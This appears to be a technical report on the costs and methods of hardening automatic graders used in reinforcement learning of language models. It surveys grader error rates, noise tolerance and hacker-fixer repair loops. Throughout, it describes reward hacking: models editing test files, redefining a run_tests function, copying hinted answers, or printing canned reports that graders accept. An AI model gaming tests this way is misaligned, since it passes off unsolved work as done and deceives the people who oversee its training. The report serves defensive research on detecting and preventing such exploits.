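# What it costs to build exploit-resistant graders for reinforcement learning

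## How automatic graders fail, and what makes up their cost

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For math, programming and a growing range of office work, AI developers use software called automatic graders to do the scoring. A grader can be a short program that compares two numbers, a suite of tests, or another language model. Every kind makes mistakes, and training pushes the model toward whatever the grader rewards, including attempts it scores highly by mistake. Making a grader harder to exploit takes engineers' time and computing power, and the cost depends on how resistant the developer wants it to be.

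For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them how this work is done. They define a task as an instruction plus the grader that scores attempts at it, and the environment as the files, tools and software the model works with. A bug-fixing task might put the model in a copy of a code repository with failing tests. The instruction asks for a fix, and the grader reruns the tests. A copy of a spreadsheet program can serve hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often serves only one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from reading the instruction to handing in the result.

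### Training on automatic rewards

Most open reasoning models now follow a method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI popularized with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a math problem, the model writes its final answer in a set place, and a program compares it with the answer key. For a programming problem, the grader runs the code on prepared test cases. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to game such graders in large training runs, and because retraining the graders takes a lot of compute. During this training, its model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

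The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second large model to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt with its siblings on the same task. If the grader gives attempt *i* the reward *r*ᵢ, usually 1 or 0, the attempt's advantage is

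*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek-AI used for each question, and the grader accepts four, all of them right. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the grader also accepts one wrong attempt, the advantage of the right attempts falls to about +1.48, and the wrong one gets the same. If the grader instead rejects one of the four right attempts, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to about −0.48, and training pushes the model away from a correct solution.

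Barber and Denain point out that when every attempt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. So a task on which all 16 attempts cheat successfully is as useless for training as an impossible one. The harm occurs earlier in training, when only some attempts cheat.

### Answer checkers, executed tests and model judges

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare an attempt with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it matches a reference. It usually errs by rejecting right answers. On math problems, such checkers were almost always correct when they accepted an answer, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

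Much of this trouble has trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections, and a period after the answer could be enough. One of the four also accepted wrong answers. It tolerated a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000, along with every other off-by-one answer it graded from that size up.

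Executed tests run what the model produced, such as a program against unit tests or a formal proof through a proof checker. They tend to accept wrong work because they cover only some of the cases that the instruction covers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bug reports, and asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, at least one patch passed but behaved differently from the reference fix. A stronger attacking model raised the figure to 57.8%. One accepted patch worked only for the exact file names in the test. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, though, and on inputs described in the bug report, differences appeared on only 8.2% of tasks for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger.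 Tests can also be too strict, especially when a language model writes them. The reference fix failed 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close these gaps.

A model judge is a language model that grades an attempt, often against a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria). It can grade work that no program can, but it leans toward accepting, and some judges have approved a response that was just a single colon. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on 500 competition math problems in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

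These tendencies are rules of thumb. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model-based grader that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. They conclude that the direction of a grader's error depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

A wrong attempt that the grader accepts is a false positive, and a right attempt that it rejects is a false negative. The false-positive rate is a share of the wrong attempts only, which makes it easy to underestimate. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which at least 2% to 3% of attempts succeed. Take a task with 2 right attempts in 100 and a grader with a false-positive rate of 5%. It accepts about five wrong attempts along with the two right ones, so roughly 70% of the reward goes to wrong work. (A single number, J, which is one minus both error rates, gives the share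 of the reward signal that survives when the errors are random.)

A grader's errors are random when the chance of misjudging an attempt depends only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on the content of the question and the attempt. A model can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, but it cannot learn to cause random ones. In the paper's experiments on sums of decimal numbers, one grader rejected right answers in a common format. This delayed training, but the model learned to write its answers another way and ended up about as good as it would have been without the error. Other graders accepted any response that contained a certain word, which either stalled the model's progress or ruined its arithmetic, depending on the word. A false positive is exploitable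 if the model can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Two graders with the same measured error rate can therefore be worth very different amounts to whoever pays for them.

An exploit is a way to earn the reward without doing what the task asks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, give a harmless example from an audit in which they told models to look for shortcuts. A model's disk-monitoring script ignored the diagnostic data it was supposed to use and printed ready-made health reports based on words in the disks' names, such as "healthy" and "failing". The grader accepted the reports.

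### Measuring robustness

Hardening means changing a grader or its environment so that exploits stop working and honest solutions still pass. Two rates measure its success. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the reward. A model told to cheat sometimes just solves the task, so Zeng and colleagues count an attack only if a model judge also confirms that it was a cheat. The honest solve rate is the share of honest attempts that the grader accepts.

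The attack success rate means little without the honest solve rate, because a grader that rejects everything would have an attack success rate of zero. This problem arises in automated repair, where one model attacks the grader and another patches it. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the checks that protect honest solutions, the success rate of the best-informed attacks ended at 57.5% instead of 63.1%, but the honest solve rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem on a smaller scale. It tested each patch against only one reference solution, and the patches came to block a legitimate programming function along with the exploits. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports both figures a buyer would want. Hardening the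 environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success was statistically unchanged (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

The honest solve rate falls both when the grader is too strict and when the model gets tasks wrong, so it is useful mainly for comparing the same model's results on the same tasks before and after hardening.

Attack success also depends on what information the attacker has. An unhinted attacker has the instruction and the environment. A hinted attacker also gets descriptions of known exploits. A grader-aware attacker can read the grader's code. The table shows all three success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs. All figures are percentages of attempts.

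| | Original graders | Grader moved to a separate machine environment | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attack success | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Hinted attack success | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Grader-aware attack success | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest solve rate | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Moving the grader out of the model's reach blocks most publicly known exploits, so the hinted rate falls steeply. It ends up below the unhinted rate, probably because the hints describe holes that no longer exist, so the hinted rate alone can make a hardened grader look more secure than it is. The grader-aware rate barely changes, because a grader-aware attacker exploits the logic of individual checks, which can only be fixed task by task.

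The unhinted rate from a handful of attempts is better read as a lower bound on the rate in training. Zhong and colleagues consider the unhinted setting realistic because a model in training sees the instruction and the environment but never the grader's code. They also describe a task on which attackers who could see the code twice found a way to distort a speed measurement, while attackers without access to it did not find one in 49 attempts. But the exploit did not strictly require seeing the code, and a training run makes far more than 49 attempts and gets a reward after each.

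Studies also report attack success both per attempt and per task, counting a task as exploitable if at least one of three attempts succeeds. After hardening, unhinted attacks succeeded in 12.1% of attempts and on 17.6% of tasks. If every attempt had had the same 12.1% chance of success, about 32% of tasks would have been exploited at least once. The remaining exploits are therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, which a developer could repair again or discard.

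### Four costs and the curve they trace

In this report, a cost curve plots the remaining attack success rate against the money spent per task, with the honest solve rate noted at each point. A point counts only if the honest solve rate has stayed close to its starting value. The slope shows how much the next improvement in robustness costs. Each of the three attack success rates has its own curve, and each curve is specific to one attacking model, because a stronger attacker finds more exploits.

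Four separate costs make up the spending. For *N* tasks, the cost per task is

*F*/*N* + *b* + *a* + *k* × *g*

*F* is the one-off cost that many tasks share, such as the cost of the software that isolates the grader. In KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing faster GPU programs, every task uses the same code to measure speed. One repair to that code protects them all, and Zhong and colleagues note that 100 repairers working separately would each reinvent it.

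The cost of building one task with its grader is *b*. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000.

The cost of auditing or repairing one task is *a*. An audit is a search for exploits, or a stronger check of an attempt that the grader has already accepted. The Terminal Bench repairs in the table cost an average of $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding any human labor and some unmetered calls to judges and reviewers.

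Last, *g* is the cost of grading one rollout and *k* is the number of rollouts per task over the whole run. People forget this term because an answer checker costs almost nothing to run, but a more expensive grader adds its cost to every rollout. DeepSeek-AI's run took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions at each step and 16 attempts at each question. That is about 5.3 million graded attempts, or about 26 per question over the run. A model judge at one cent per attempt would have added about $53,000, and a check at one dollar per attempt would have added $5.3 million.

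Different decisions affect different terms. Adding tasks spreads *F* over more tasks and leaves the other three terms unchanged. Training longer on the same tasks raises only the grading cost. Running a cheap check on every rollout and a more expensive one on a few keeps *g* low, but the model may learn to fool the cheap check.

A developer with a fixed budget can start by estimating how much random error and how many exploitable tasks training can tolerate, since this determines how much robustness is worth buying. The next step is to find out what it costs to build a task by hand and to measure how many existing tasks a model can exploit. Repairs that apply to many tasks should come before repairs to single tasks because they cost less per task. Where no program can do the grading, the developer then has to work out the compute cost of model judges and how best to use a limited number of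 strong checks during training. The developer can then divide the remaining money between more tasks and better-checked ones, and consider whether the same split still makes sense for tasks near the limit of what models can do.

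## How much random grading error training can absorb

A robustness target has to allow for two kinds of error, and random error is the simpler kind. It only adds noise to the reward, and training can tolerate a lot of noise. How much depends on the model, the difficulty of the tasks, and whether the errors affect single attempts or whole groups.

### Where J comes from

Let *r*\* be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the grader's verdict. With a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b*, the grader accepts a wrong attempt with probability *a* and a right one with probability 1 − *b*. One line covers both cases:

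expected *r* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *r*\*

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share *s* of the group's attempts is right, that average is expected to be *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*, and subtracting it leaves

(1 − *a* − *b*) × (*r*\* − *s*)

The constant term *a* cancels because it was added to every attempt's reward. With a perfect grader, the result would have been *r*\* − *s*, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J = 1 − *a* − *b*.

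A grader that accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. Flipping 40% of all verdicts at random makes both error rates 0.4 and leaves a J of 0.2. At 50%, the verdicts are unrelated to correctness and J is zero. The model judge that accepted a third of wrong math answers would have a J of 0.50 if its errors were random, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same problems.

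GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, which changes the result for hard tasks. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap in average advantage between right and wrong attempts is J/σ. The division hardly matters on a task that the model solves a quarter of the time, but on a task it solves 2% of the time, false positives inflate σ. For groups of 16 attempts at the harder task, this implies that a grader with 30% false negatives and no false positives keeps about 71% of the gap that a perfect grader would give. A grader with 30% false positives and no false negatives has the same J of 0.7 but keeps only about 40%.

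### The predicted regimes

Rad and colleagues follow *p*, the model's chance of getting a given task wrong. In their simplest model, where an attempt is either good or bad, *p* changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, *p* falls toward zero and errors only slow it down. A J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as a perfect grader. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, the grader accepts wrong attempts more readily than right ones, and training makes the model worse until it almost never succeeds.

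This assumes that the errors are truly random and that the model already solves the task occasionally, since training changes nothing when *p* is exactly 1. The derivation also assumes small updates and averages over the random variation in a finite group.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that training uses no KL penalty, since many developers add one to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. With the penalty, *p* settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J means it settles at a higher error rate. Noise then lowers the final accuracy, and more training does not restore it.

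### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at set rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows this percentage after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

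| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The gain from training was roughly proportional to J. At a J of 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with a clean grader. Two passes are too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that open.

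At a J of 0.3, the run with only false negatives scored 1.4 points higher than the run with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast the last errors disappear late in training. But in their analysis, the error rate falls faster at the end when there are no false negatives, which would favor the run with only false positives. The standard deviation is a more likely explanation. At the model's starting accuracy, with groups of eight, the run with only false negatives should initially learn about 1.25 times as fast as the other.

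Larger models have learned despite much heavier noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for entire questions, so right answers to those questions were graded as wrong and wrong answers as right. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, according to Gupta and Joshi. Without noise it reached 75.85%. But Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped only 30% of questions, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

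So a positive J does not guarantee that a particular model will learn. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that a model's tolerance for grading error depends on how good it already is at that kind of task. Qwen2.5-7B held up on math even with random rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing useful from them. Random rewards helped neither model on logic puzzles that were hard for both.

There is also reason to distrust the high Qwen scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-tuned sibling, saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama, so it had probably seen the test set before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated arithmetic problems instead, on which the model made stable gains only with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-7B is a different model, but it is still safer to treat the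 40% figure as an upper limit than as a design target.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems. They got clean verdicts by running the tests, then flipped every verdict in randomly selected groups. With clean verdicts, the model scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems, on a measure close to the average share of tests passed. With up to 20% of groups flipped, its score stayed within one point of that. At 30% it lost about two points, and at 40% the score dropped sharply. These are averages over three to six runs, and at 20% the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points.

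Errors on single attempts lowered scores more than errors on whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the grades of 10% of individual attempts, or 10% of individual test results, the best score during training fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, though most of these settings had only one or two runs. J is 0.8 in every case, so it cannot explain the difference. When a whole group flips, every advantage in it changes sign. Nine groups in ten push the model the right way and one pushes it the opposite way, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. When attempts flip independently, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one error, which scrambles the ranking within those groups.

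A grader can also reject every attempt at a question, perhaps because the answer key is corrupt. This does less damage than the other two patterns, because the developer pays for rollouts that teach the model nothing but the model doesn't learn anything wrong.

This experiment has two limitations. Plesner and colleagues chose which verdicts to flip anew each time a problem came up, whereas errors in a real test suite recur on every pass. They also kept a fixed penalty for answers without a code block, which gave some clean signal even when the verdicts were pure noise.

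The effect of random grading errors also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which randomly flipping single verdicts lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, but no clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

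### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can also adjust the reward instead of changing the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

Their backward correction replaces the reward *r* with (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). For *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, an accepted attempt earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. On average, a right attempt then earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as with a perfect grader. The method requires knowing both error rates, and it becomes unstable as J, the denominator, shrinks. If the grader flips 40% of verdicts, the two rewards become 3 and −2, so each mistake has a large effect on the update.

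The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, *b*. It weights an accepted attempt by *b* and a rejected one by *b* − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is zero for right attempts and −J for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from wrong attempts. To estimate *b* during training, Cai and colleagues had a small model recheck a random sample of rejected answers and counted how many rejections it overturned.

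GRPO's normalization cancels both corrections. Each correction replaces the two possible rewards with two other numbers, but subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages as the uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update.

The derivation of J shows that, before normalization, random errors shrink the expected update without changing its direction. Such corrections can therefore restore the update's size but cannot recover information lost to the errors. A higher learning rate would also restore the size, so part of any measured gain may come from dropping the group normalization.

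The forward correction produced large gains under artificial noise. In one test, Cai and colleagues made the false-negative rate 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with 20% false positives throughout. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training and 31.9% with the forward correction. With a real rule-based checker, the same correction added only 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. It still worked well when the estimate of *b* was wrong, while the backward correction got worse when the estimates were too high. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts advantages for an assumed error rate, the choice of which trades learning speed against stability.

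Corrections fail when the errors follow the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang, whose study Gupta and Joshi summarize, replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers the model had produced. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The forward correction did not help even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys did. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly used each model's most common wrong answer as the key. Qwen models still improved on new problems with nearly all keys corrupted, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did poorly on new problems. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

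### Which random errors to leave in place

If training time grows as 1/J, a developer can put a price on random errors. Let *C* be the compute that a run with a perfect grader would spend per task. Raising J from J₁ to J₂ then saves about

*C* × (1/J₁ − 1/J₂)

per task, and a repair that costs more than this isn't worth buying for its effect on random errors. Plesner and colleagues needed about 64 GPU-hours for a run on 374 problems. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is 34 cents per problem, and going from a J of 0.9 to a perfect grader would save about four cents of it. No human can review a problem for four cents. Suppose instead that a long office task gets 100 attempts at $1 each. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 then saves about $32, which might pay for an automatic repair but probably not for an hour of an engineer's time.

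A single fix that covers every task is better value because it costs so little per task. Loosening a checker that is too strict about punctuation is the obvious case. The benefit of adding a second grader to catch wrongful rejections is less certain. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step, when a small model judge reviews everything the rule-based checker rejects. When Cai and colleagues tried such a review without their gradient correction, three of their four models had a lower average score than with the plain checker.

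The formula understates the damage in a few situations. Random false positives on tasks the model rarely solves do more harm than J implies, as the calculation for 2% tasks showed, so money for hard tasks should go first to rejecting wrong work. Answer keys that match a common mistake also do more harm and are worth correcting one by one. Training tolerates less grading error when the model is weak or the KL penalty is strong. A developer with a fixed training budget ends up with a less accurate model, because it can't add training steps to make up for the noise.

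Estimating J takes little work. If a developer hand-checks 200 right and 200 wrong attempts from the model in training, and the error rates are around 10% and 20%, the estimate is accurate to about ±0.07. The same sample also helps the developer check whether the formula applies. If the wrongly accepted attempts look alike, the errors probably aren't random, and the model may be able to learn to exploit them.

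## How many exploitable tasks training can absorb

Estimating J from a few hundred hand-checked attempts assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant. If the errors are systematic, training can change those rates by making the model produce wrongly accepted attempts more often, so a J measured before training may not hold during it.

### Why the starting error rate misleads

Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on decimal sums. The models got about 20% of the sums right at the start and about 90% after training with a perfect grader. One faulty grader accepted any answer within 10% of the right one. For graders of this type, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, and learning stalled. Qwen ended up getting 69.2% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% with the perfect grader. A grader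 that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points.

Egashira and colleagues made the faulty grader stricter by cutting its accepted range in half, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The stricter grader started with fewer false positives but produced a worse model, probably because the reward now pushed the model to guess too high or too low.

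They then trained about 60 more copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a grader that accepted any response containing one particular three-token phrase. For each phrase they computed a conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would have given to the responses containing it. A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be right. The table shows four of these runs.

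| Phrase the grader rewards | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The graders for "reason step by" and "to the result" both start with a J of nearly 0.9, yet one run ended at 2% and the other at 68%. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "To the result" appears in ordinary correct working, so the model kept doing sums, but training put little pressure on it to get better at them. "Let me verify" was rarer and appeared with wrong answers, and the model stopped using it.

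To harm training, an exploit must also be something the model can find, and it must earn reward reliably. A grader that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced Qwen3-1.7B to 0.6% correct answers, but it had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word. When the grader accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't learn the exploit. So a repair that makes a destructive exploit fail half the time may be nearly as good as one that removes it, at least where honest solutions are easy to learn.

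### The fixed ratio

Suppose that on some task the model solves the problem honestly in a share *h* of its attempts, uses an exploit in a share *e*, and fails in the rest. The grader gives honest solutions and exploits the same reward. Suppose also that each training step multiplies the probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor *m* and then divides all probabilities by a number *Z* so that they add up to one. After the step, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions is

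(*m* × *e* / *Z*) / (*m* × *h* / *Z*) = *e* / *h*

Training removes the failures, but exploits stay the same share of passes, *e*/(*h* + *e*), where *h* and *e* are the model's starting rates of honest solutions and exploits. If the model starts with 30% honest solutions and 2% exploits, about 6% of passes end up as exploits. If it starts with 2% of each, half do.

J ranks the second case above the first, although the second is worse. The grader accepts 2 of every 70 wrong attempts in the first case, which gives a J of 0.97, and 2 of every 98 in the second, which gives 0.98. In both cases J falls toward zero during training, because the only wrong attempts left are the ones the grader accepts.

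The assumption of equal growth has some theoretical support. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result. When training uses a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal model gives each response its original probability times exp(*r*/β), up to rescaling, where *r* is the reward. Every accepted response gets the same boost, so training changes how often the model passes but not the proportions of different responses among its passes.

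For a mix of tasks, the expected share of passes that end up as exploits is the average of *e*/(*h* + *e*) over all tasks, where *h* and *e* are the model's starting rates of honest solutions and exploits. If 100 tasks out of 1,000 are exploitable and the model starts with 30% honest solutions and 2% exploits on each of those, the share is about 0.6%. If it starts with 2% of each, the share is 5%. Under this idealization, the damage grows in proportion to the number of exploitable tasks, with no threshold beyond which it suddenly gets worse.

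A training log can mislead because the share of exploits among all passes can rise even when the ratio of exploits to honest solutions on each task stays the same. For example, a model might solve one task half the time with no exploit available, and start on another with 2% honest solutions and 2% exploits. At first, exploits are 2 of every 54 passes, or about 4%. Once the model always passes both tasks, exploits are a quarter of all passes, although the ratio on each task hasn't changed. Li and colleagues measured an increase of almost 6 percentage points from this effect alone in their setup.

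### What breaks the fixed ratio

Many exploits work every time, while an honest attempt may fail. In the case with 30% honest solutions and 2% exploits, the average reward is 0.32. Honest attempts average 0.31, just below that, and exploits earn 1. If the model cannot tell in advance which honest attempts will succeed, training can't reinforce only those, so it shifts the model toward the exploit. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions stays fixed only as long as the model can turn its failures into honest solutions, so the drift should be worst on tasks where it has stopped improving.

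Training also favors responses the model already gives often. For a model with separate parameters for every task, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded responses changes in proportion to (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − *V*), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two responses and *V* is the model's pass rate on the task. The ratio therefore shifts toward the more common response until the model always passes. Since the formula compares individual responses, one exploit written the same way each time could outgrow honest solutions that are more frequent in total but all written differently.

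The most important complication is that a single model learns all the tasks at once. Li and colleagues isolated this effect in a setting small enough to compute exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The grader accepted the right product and one designated wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the number of wrong answers the grader accepted constant.

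Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5% and the model reached 97.4% accuracy. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, an average of 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training, with a range of 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. When each problem got its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

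All tasks update the same weights, so accepting an exploit on one task makes it more likely on every task, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Li and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: an exploit tends to gain on honest solutions when the share of tasks that accept it exceeds the model's pass rate. Each task is weighted by how often the model tries the exploit on it. For example, if the model tries an exploit equally often on all tasks and it works on 40% of them, the exploit tends to spread while the model passes 20% of the time and shrink once it passes more than 40%. The derivation covers only one of several effects of similar size, so the rule can suggest a direction but can't locate the turning point.

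The share of problems an exploit had to work on before it became more common depended on the training method. It was about 27% with GRPO and groups of eight, and 7% with plain gradient steps. At three times the standard learning rate, an exploit that worked on all the problems raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong by 60 percentage points, while one that worked on a single problem still became less common. At even higher rates, single-problem exploits became more common too.

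Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances, so an audit that only counts them would rate the repairs equally. One stopped the grader from accepting a wrong answer shared by all problems, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers specific to each problem. The first repair left the model 8 points more accurate at the standard learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. A stronger KL penalty did not replace a repair. It kept the model closer to its original mix of right and wrong answers, which also stopped training from eliminating exploits that worked on only one problem.

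Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, arrive at a threshold by another route. They write *q* for the share of accepted attempts that are exploits and show that *q* grows whenever

*L* + *q* × *D* > 0

*D* measures how differently honest solutions and exploits change the model's parameters. It is never negative, so a larger *q* always pushes toward more exploits. *L* is positive if the parameter change that favors honest solutions over failures also favors exploits over honest solutions, and negative if it favors honest solutions over exploits. In the simulation, a small model chose among 48 fixed responses on each of eight tasks, starting at *L* = −1 and *D* = 4, which puts the threshold at *q* = 25%. When exploits were 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

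The 25% threshold depends on the features of the rejected answers. Moya and colleagues changed only those features, which altered *L*. By the same formula, one version then has no threshold, so any exploit grows, and another has a threshold of 75%.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a digit-replacement task whose grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying it always passed the grader. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. If the ratio of right answers to exploits had stayed the same, about half of the accepted answers would have been right.

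A developer could not have seen this in the reward curve. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, attempts and verdicts from a training run are the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so no monitor with only this record is guaranteed to detect exploits. The proof allows for any possible definition of a right answer. A person who reads the attempts has some idea of what a right answer is, and would notice a model that rewrites its own tests. Exploits that look like honest work need a separate check.

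### One exploit everywhere

Language models do worst when a single exploit works on every task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one with the tests. The models could solve the puzzle or edit either file to make the tests pass. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat.

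The other six models first went through ordinary fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, contained hacking. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

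To see whether more examples would change this, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three 3B models on them. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three shares, but got there sooner when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at about 45% to 52% with the other two. These experiments varied the fine-tuning data, while the exploit was available on every reinforcement learning task throughout.

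A model doesn't need such examples if the exploit is simple enough. The blog post *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems whose grader called a function named run_tests, which the model's own code could redefine. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked about 79% of the time on evaluation problems.

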